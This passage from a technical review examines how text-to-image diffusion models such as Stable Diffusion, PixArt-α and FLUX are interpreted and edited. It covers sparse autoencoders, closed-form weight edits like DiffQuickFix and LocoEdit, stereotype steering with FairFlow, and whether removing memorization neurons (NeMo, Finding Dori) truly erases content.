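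The layout can also be fixed while the objects in it can still change. When the researchers tried to move a book into the top left during the middle stage, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into another book. Style probably isn't decided at a single step either. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could shift the colours at high noise, and a palette consists of broad areas, while brushwork is fine detail that can only form later, at lower noise.

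### An autoencoder that adjusts to the step

Separate SAEs make it hard to follow one feature through time. *TIDE*, by Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, instead uses one SAE for all steps in each of PixArt-α's 28 blocks and adjusts the activation $x$ to the noise level first:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

The scale and shift start from values that PixArt-α uses to adapt its layers to each step. On held-out data, this scale-and-shift adjustment lowered the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens had a larger effect on similarity, raising it to 0.962 without the adjustment and 0.964 with it.

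Huang and colleagues found that the features changed abruptly at the step where contours appeared, and interpreted this change as a switch from coarse to fine generation. Their training penalises differences between features at neighbouring steps, so it may have smoothed the features' changes before and after that step.

Adjusting SAEs to the denoising step gives a modest gain, which suggests that much of what their features represent stays the same across steps. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs without this adjustment, yet in both SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion XL the mix of active features stabilised quickly over the denoising steps.

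### When steps become layers

Developers distil a slow model into a fast one by training the fast one to finish a picture in a few steps, so each step covers a wide range of noise levels. Gandikota and Bau used prompts from the COCO collection to compare the picture predicted at each step with the finished one. Stable Diffusion XL took about 30% of its steps to establish the structure, while its distilled versions established it in the first step.

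The training objective helps to explain this. An ordinary model's best prediction at the start of denoising is a blurred average, but distillation methods often penalise unrealistic pictures, using a second network or a comparison of whole distributions. The distilled model therefore has to produce one arrangement immediately, and different starting noises tend to produce similar pictures.

Gandikota and Bau tested the role of the first step by running it with the original model and the remaining steps with the distilled one.

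| Model | Steps | FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 12.74 | 9.22 |
| Distilled | 4 | 15.52 | 0.64 |
| Original for the first step, then distilled | 4 | 10.79 | 0.64 |

Changing only the first of the four steps more than recovered the loss, so that step strongly influences how well the pictures cover the variety of real scenes.

A one-step model has no sequence of steps, so any order in its work has to appear across layers. In SDXL Turbo, for example, different blocks handle composition, detail and texture. Distillation probably did not create this division, because the same SAE features also work in the original Stable Diffusion XL. Small sets of added weights that control one attribute also transfer from an original model to its distilled versions. One set that makes people look older changed the CLIP score by 20.4% in the original model it was trained on, and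 by 17.8% to 27.1% in four distilled versions. Distillation seems to compress the order over steps while leaving the roles of the layers largely intact.

The roles of network blocks and denoising steps need to be measured separately. A block that handles texture runs at every step of a multi-step model, but at the first step the latent is too noisy to hold fine detail. Li and colleagues' results for late blocks in the one-step Qwen-Image therefore can't be compared directly with Tinaz and colleagues' results for late steps.

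The two orders can also coincide. Of the relation head and the shape head in Wang and colleagues' small transformer, the deeper one also acts later. A coarse-to-fine order doesn't require noise either. *Switti* (2024) describes a generator that builds a picture at increasing resolutions instead of denoising it, and switching the prompt at the last two resolutions barely affected what the picture showed.

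## Does changing the located part remove or correct the content?

Causal tracing and prompt replacement affect only single runs of a model, as did the feature changes that Mazur and colleagues used to correct the colour of a stop sign. Weight edits are permanent, so they can test whether a layer stores content such as Van Gogh's style. Many researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found where the content is stored.

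### Rewriting one matrix

Basu and colleagues found that only the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder could restore lost content. They used this finding to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix, which changes only the final linear map, one of the layer's four weight matrices.

To remove Van Gogh's style, the user supplies a pair of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". Let $k$ be the vector that attention produces at the last token of "Van Gogh", just before the final map. Let $v$ be the output that the unedited layer gives for "painting". The new map $W$ should turn $k$ into $v$ but stay close to the original map $W'$. With $N$ pairs of captions, DiffQuickFix minimises

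$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original weights. This expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

$$\sum_i (Wk_i - v_i)\,k_i^T + \lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the new weights directly:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

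The calculation needs no training images and takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that it is about 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the U-Net.

With a single pair of captions, the effect on any input $x$ simplifies to

$$Wx = W'x + \frac{k\cdot x}{\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v - W'k)$$

The edit therefore adds the same correction, $v - W'k$, to every input, in proportion to how far that input points along $k$.

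Here is an invented example in two dimensions. Suppose that $W'$ is the identity matrix, "Van Gogh" gives $k = (1, 0)$, "painting" gives $v = (0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.25$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
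| "Van Gogh", (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| A name that partly overlaps with it, (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.12, −0.32) |
| A phrase at right angles to it, (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

"Van Gogh" now produces most of the output for "painting", and a smaller $\lambda$ would bring the two outputs closer. The second row shows that an edit can also damage the output for a related artist. The third shows that an edit can miss a phrase that refers to Van Gogh.

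### What the edit changed in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues tested the edit on the styles of five artists, including Van Gogh and Monet, and on five objects, including Snoopy and the robot R2-D2. The edited model drew generic robots when the prompt asked for R2-D2. CLIP scores between the pictures and the removed concepts fell about as much as they did with two methods that fine-tune the U-Net. A single edit could also remove ten concepts at once. Scores for concepts outside the edit hardly changed, so a model without Van Gogh's style could still imitate Monet.

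They also updated five facts that the model had wrong or out of date. For example, the model drew Donald Trump as president of the United States, and the edit replaced him with Joe Biden, who held the office at the time. The average CLIP score with the old answers fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new answers rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The rise makes this better evidence than a falling score for a style, because a damaged picture would match both answers poorly.

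To test localization, Basu and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to each of the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder. None of these edits had the intended effect, and the pictures looked much like those of the unedited model, so the location matters for this method.

However, the comparison has the same bias towards early layers as the causal tracing before it, so an edit at the ninth layer could fail even if the encoder determines the name's meaning there. It also left out the encoder's 12 MLP layers, although researchers had located facts in the MLP layers of language models.

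The first layer may not store the style, even though editing it removes the style from the picture. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "a painting" in the prompt also removes the style, and the prompt doesn't store the brushstrokes. DiffQuickFix similarly makes one phrase act like another, but inside the text encoder. It changes no weights in the U-Net, which generates the image. Basu and colleagues accept that the concepts remain in the U-Net and that a suitable prompt could still bring them out.

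In their own tests, after the edit for Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced his style. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared when a prompt mentioned the scenery of Paris. In both cases, words that the edit had not covered led the model to generate the content.

The edit did work on a misspelling of Van Gogh's name and on most paraphrases, such as "tormented Dutch artist". Basu and colleagues suggest that it failed on "Starry night painting" because that prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", but neither does "tormented Dutch artist". The edit may have appeared to work on that phrase only because the unedited model associates it less strongly with him, so researchers testing paraphrases should first check what each one produces without the edit.

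### Editing the keys and values of a few layers

LocoEdit applies the same calculation inside the U-Net. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* introduced both LocoEdit and LocoGen, which searches for layers that change the image when only they receive a different prompt. In each layer that LocoGen selects, LocoEdit rewrites the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values.

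Let the rows of $X$ be the text vectors at the last token of the subject in prompts such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". Let the rows of $X_t$ be the corresponding vectors from prompts such as "a house in the style of a painting". If $\hat W$ is the original key matrix, the new one is

$$W = (X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(X^T X_t \hat W + \lambda \hat W)$$

and the value matrix follows the same formula. The new keys make image positions attend to "Gogh" roughly as they would attend to "painting", and the new values make them receive what "painting" would have delivered.

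The method worked in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion XL. It updated facts with similar success in all four, but weakened styles more in v1.5 and OpenJourney than in the other two. Some of the remaining style may come through CLIP's end markers, which also summarise the prompt, because the formula does not target their vectors.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as DiffQuickFix at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at removing objects. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the weaker object removal to LocoEdit changing only some of an object's characteristics, though they consider this enough to remove the features that make a trademarked character recognisable. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing. After a style edit, it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with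 DiffQuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with DiffQuickFix.

They also compared editing the selected layers with editing every cross-attention layer. For some objects and facts, editing every layer produced wrong images where the smaller edit produced correct ones. These few examples show only that a small edit can be better than a very large one. Comparing the selected layers with a few chosen at random would test whether the choice of layers matters.

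They also looked for single neurons within the selected layers of v1.5. They ranked the entries of the key and value vectors by how much their values differed between prompts with and without an artist's name, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style. Removing more weakened it further but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same neurons contribute to other content.

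LocoEdit failed in DeepFloyd. LocoGen had located layers that controlled Van Gogh's style in that model, but editing their weights produced incoherent pictures. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to the T5 text encoder, which spreads information about the artist over many tokens, so changing how the layers treat the last token is not enough.

That would explain why a style survives the edit, but not as well why the pictures lost their meaning. The vector at "Gogh" in T5 may contain so much of the rest of the sentence that a correction aimed at it also disturbs the vectors of other words. Either way, DeepFloyd shows that a layer can control a style when given a different prompt and still be a poor place for this kind of edit.

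### Fine-tuning only the located blocks

Closed-form edits need a linear map and a clear target for its output. Fine-tuning can change any weights, but it takes more compute and can damage unrelated content. Zarei and colleagues used their ranking of transformer blocks to choose which blocks of PixArt-α to fine-tune.

To remove a concept, the method first generates pictures from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a character running", then uses the ordinary training loss to teach the model to produce those pictures from "a photo of the Batman running". It updates only five of the model's 28 blocks. It was tested mainly on the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α imitates best.

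After 200 training steps, fine-tuning only the located blocks removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and it did less harm to related styles and general image quality. Training was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. These savings are smaller than the share of frozen blocks might suggest because every training step still runs all 28 blocks to compute the loss.

Adding content gave a similar result. Zarei and colleagues used DreamBooth, a method that links a new subject to an unused word, to teach the model a particular dog from a few photographs. They fine-tuned only the nine blocks that ranked highest for dogs in general. Its pictures matched new prompts, such as a request for the dog in origami style, better than those of a fully fine-tuned model. Known breeds such as huskies also kept their appearance better.

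Both experiments compare a few selected blocks with all 28. Changing fewer weights is likely to preserve more of the model wherever those weights are, so better preservation is weak evidence for the ranking. The successful removal is stronger evidence, because changing five poorly chosen blocks might not have been enough to remove the content. Fine-tuning the five lowest-ranked blocks, or five random ones, would show how much the choice of blocks contributed.

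### Steering away from stereotypes

*FairFlow* includes that kind of comparison, although it changes activations instead of weights. It aims to correct the tendency of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to draw people in a given occupation as members of one group.

The researchers ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. During the early denoising steps, they copied the image tokens' activations at one layer from the first run into the second, then measured how closely the resulting picture matched the one from the first run. In FLUX.1-dev, the effect peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. For Stable Diffusion 3, they selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22.

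For each selected layer $l$, they then trained a vector $c_l$ that moves the activations for one group towards those for another. During the early part of generation, FairFlow adds a multiple of this vector to the image tokens and restores their original length:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \alpha c_l, \qquad \tilde h_l = \frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert \hat h_l\rVert}\,\hat h_l$$

They evaluated the method on portraits of people in 100 occupations that they had not used in training. A program classified the faces, and the fairness score measures how evenly the $n$ groups appear:

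$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lvert p_i - 1/n\rvert}{2(1 - 1/n)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. With two groups, an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.6, and pictures of only one group score 0.

FairFlow raised the average score over gender, race and their combinations from 0.128 to 0.548 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.148 to 0.582 in Stable Diffusion 3. The CLIP score fell by only about 2% in both models. On Stable Diffusion 3, the closest competing method reached 0.523, but its pictures were much worse. FairFlow added 0.056 seconds per picture.

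The next table shows how much the choice of layers mattered in Stable Diffusion 3. The last column gives MUSIQ, a learned measure of image quality, averaged over the three settings.

| Layers steered | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race | Fairness, gender and race | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.749 |
| Selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | 0.715 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.745 |
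| Bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.747 |
| Selected layers, weaker steering | 0.467 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.719 |

Steering the selected layers gave the highest fairness, but steering random layers produced 65% to 72% of the same improvement and preserved image quality better. Weaker steering at the selected layers gave slightly lower average fairness than normal-strength steering at random layers, and image quality was still worse. A sound comparison would adjust the strength for each set of layers until image quality was equal. Without it, the table supports some advantage for the selected layers but not the paper's claim that stereotypes depend on a few specific ones.

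FairFlow also leaves the learned stereotype in place and corrects only what the model shows. The weights stay the same, and an operator balances the groups by choosing a direction vector and how often to add it. Without the added vectors, the model would draw the same people as before.

### Switching off memorized images

Memorized training images allow a more exact test of removal than styles or stereotypes do. For some captions in its training data, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces the original picture almost pixel for pixel, whatever the starting noise. A program can compare the output with the original, so nobody has to judge whether a trace of Van Gogh's style remains.

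In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons responsible for copying training images. They searched the cross-attention value layers in the downsampling half and the middle of the U-Net, because blocking layers there had the strongest effect on copying.

The NeMo method first finds neurons whose activation for a memorized caption is far from its usual range. It switches off more and more of them until the model stops copying the training image. To detect copying quickly, it checks whether the network's first noise predictions are unusually similar across several starting noises, as they are for a memorized caption. It then switches the neurons back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time, and leaves off only those that would make the copying resume.

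For captions that produced exact copies, the median number of neurons left was four. Switching them off lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the pictures still matched their captions about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80.

For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies of training images. Captions that reproduced only part of a training image, such as its composition, needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third needed 50 or more.

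Because of the random control, this is stronger evidence for a specific location than most style edits provide. Hintersdorf and colleagues could also switch off up to 750 of the neurons they had found without noticeably reducing the quality of ordinary pictures. They concluded that single neurons are often responsible for memorizing a training image.

### The copies that remained

All five people who wrote that paper later contributed to *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), which challenges its conclusion. *Finding Dori* tested whether a model could still produce the memorized images from inputs other than the original captions. It examined two methods, NeMo and Wanda. Wanda comes from work on language models and removes weights that have both a large value and a strong input. In the table, an image counts as copied if at least one of ten pictures closely matched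 it.

| Model and treatment | Images copied from the original caption | Images copied from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Before any treatment, the v1.4 captions reproduced 98% of the images. NeMo and Wanda had therefore broken the link between most captions and their images without removing the images from the model.

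Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether a suitable input could make the model draw any picture, which would mean that it need not have memorized the images it reproduced. They applied the same procedure to training images that the model had not memorized. It produced no close copies of them, and producing one reliably took more than ten times as much effort. The memorized images must therefore have come largely from the model's weights.

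They then took 100 different inputs that all led to the same memorized image and, with the starting noise held fixed, compared the activations at the first denoising step. These activations differed about as much as the activations for the captions of 100 different memorized images. The weights that Wanda selected for removal also varied with the input, overlapping by less than 60% in most layers.

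NeMo's selections overlapped more, at over 80% in most layers. But NeMo often selected no neurons in three of the seven layers, and two empty selections count as complete overlap. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, the overlap was only about 60%.

These differences do not rule out a small shared mechanism. An average over thousands of activations could hide a few neurons that respond the same way to all 100 inputs, and paths that differ at the first step may converge later. Attempts to remove more of the model give better evidence about whether such a mechanism exists. Kowalczuk and colleagues kept adding neurons to NeMo's list as they found new inputs that produced the images, but the model could still reproduce them. When Wanda removed 10% of the weights instead of 1%, the copying stopped, but the model's other pictures were badly damaged.

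Fine-tuning the whole U-Net worked better. This fine-tuning trained it to respond to many of these inputs with pictures that resembled the memorized image but did not copy it, and included ordinary training images to protect its other abilities. Afterwards, other inputs could reproduce only 2% of the memorized images in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0. Image quality did not suffer, and FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61 in v1.4.

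Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as further evidence that memorization is spread through the model. But unlike NeMo, their method changes all the weights and uses many inputs for each image. NeMo's failure with a growing list of inputs and their own failure with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, suggest that using many inputs is not enough by itself. The low figures also come from the same kind of input that the model was trained against, so another kind might still recover more.

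### What a successful edit proves

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a study of language models, warns against using edits alone to confirm a location. A successful edit doesn't show that changing the edited component was necessary or the best choice, or that stronger localization leads to a better edit.

All three problems occur in image models. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit remove the same artist's style from Stable Diffusion v1.5, one by editing the first layer of the text encoder and the other by editing two cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Since either edit works, neither location is necessary. Editing random layers produced most of FairFlow's improvement, and in DeepFloyd the edit failed at the located layers.

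A successful edit therefore shows that the changed weights control a route from the tested prompts to the content. Saying that the weights store the content is a stronger claim, because it implies that changing them should remove the content whichever words or images led to it. The examples of "starry night painting" and the scenery of Paris contradict that claim for DiffQuickFix, and the inputs in *Finding Dori* contradict it for memorized images.

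*Finding NeMo* already offers the best defence of localization. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out. If so, the later paper does not refute the localization, because the trigger can be in one place even if the image is not. The results of the random control and of the failed edits at other layers of the text encoder also still stand. The inputs that recovered the images were not ordinary prompts, so the located neurons may still be the main route for the captions people would type.

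Memorized images may be a special case. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish between removing one picture and removing a concept such as a style, and their results do not show that styles are as spread out as memorized images. But concepts can also return by other routes, as nudity did on some prompts after Bae and colleagues removed the channels for it.

The reply is correct if localization means finding a place where the model's output can be controlled. Such control is enough for some uses, such as a service that accepts only written prompts and mainly needs to prevent accidental copying. It does not show that switching off a few neurons permanently solves the problem in a model with public weights, because anyone with the weights can supply inputs that bypass the text encoder.

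A test of whether the model still stores the content would have to avoid the edited route. For Van Gogh, one could partly cover one of his paintings with noise and have the edited model restore it from a prompt that doesn't name him. After DiffQuickFix, the U-Net would restore the brushwork as well as before if the prompt's vectors were the same, because the edit doesn't change the U-Net's weights. After LocoEdit or fine-tuning, the result could show whether the model had lost the ability to produce his style or only the link between his name and that style.
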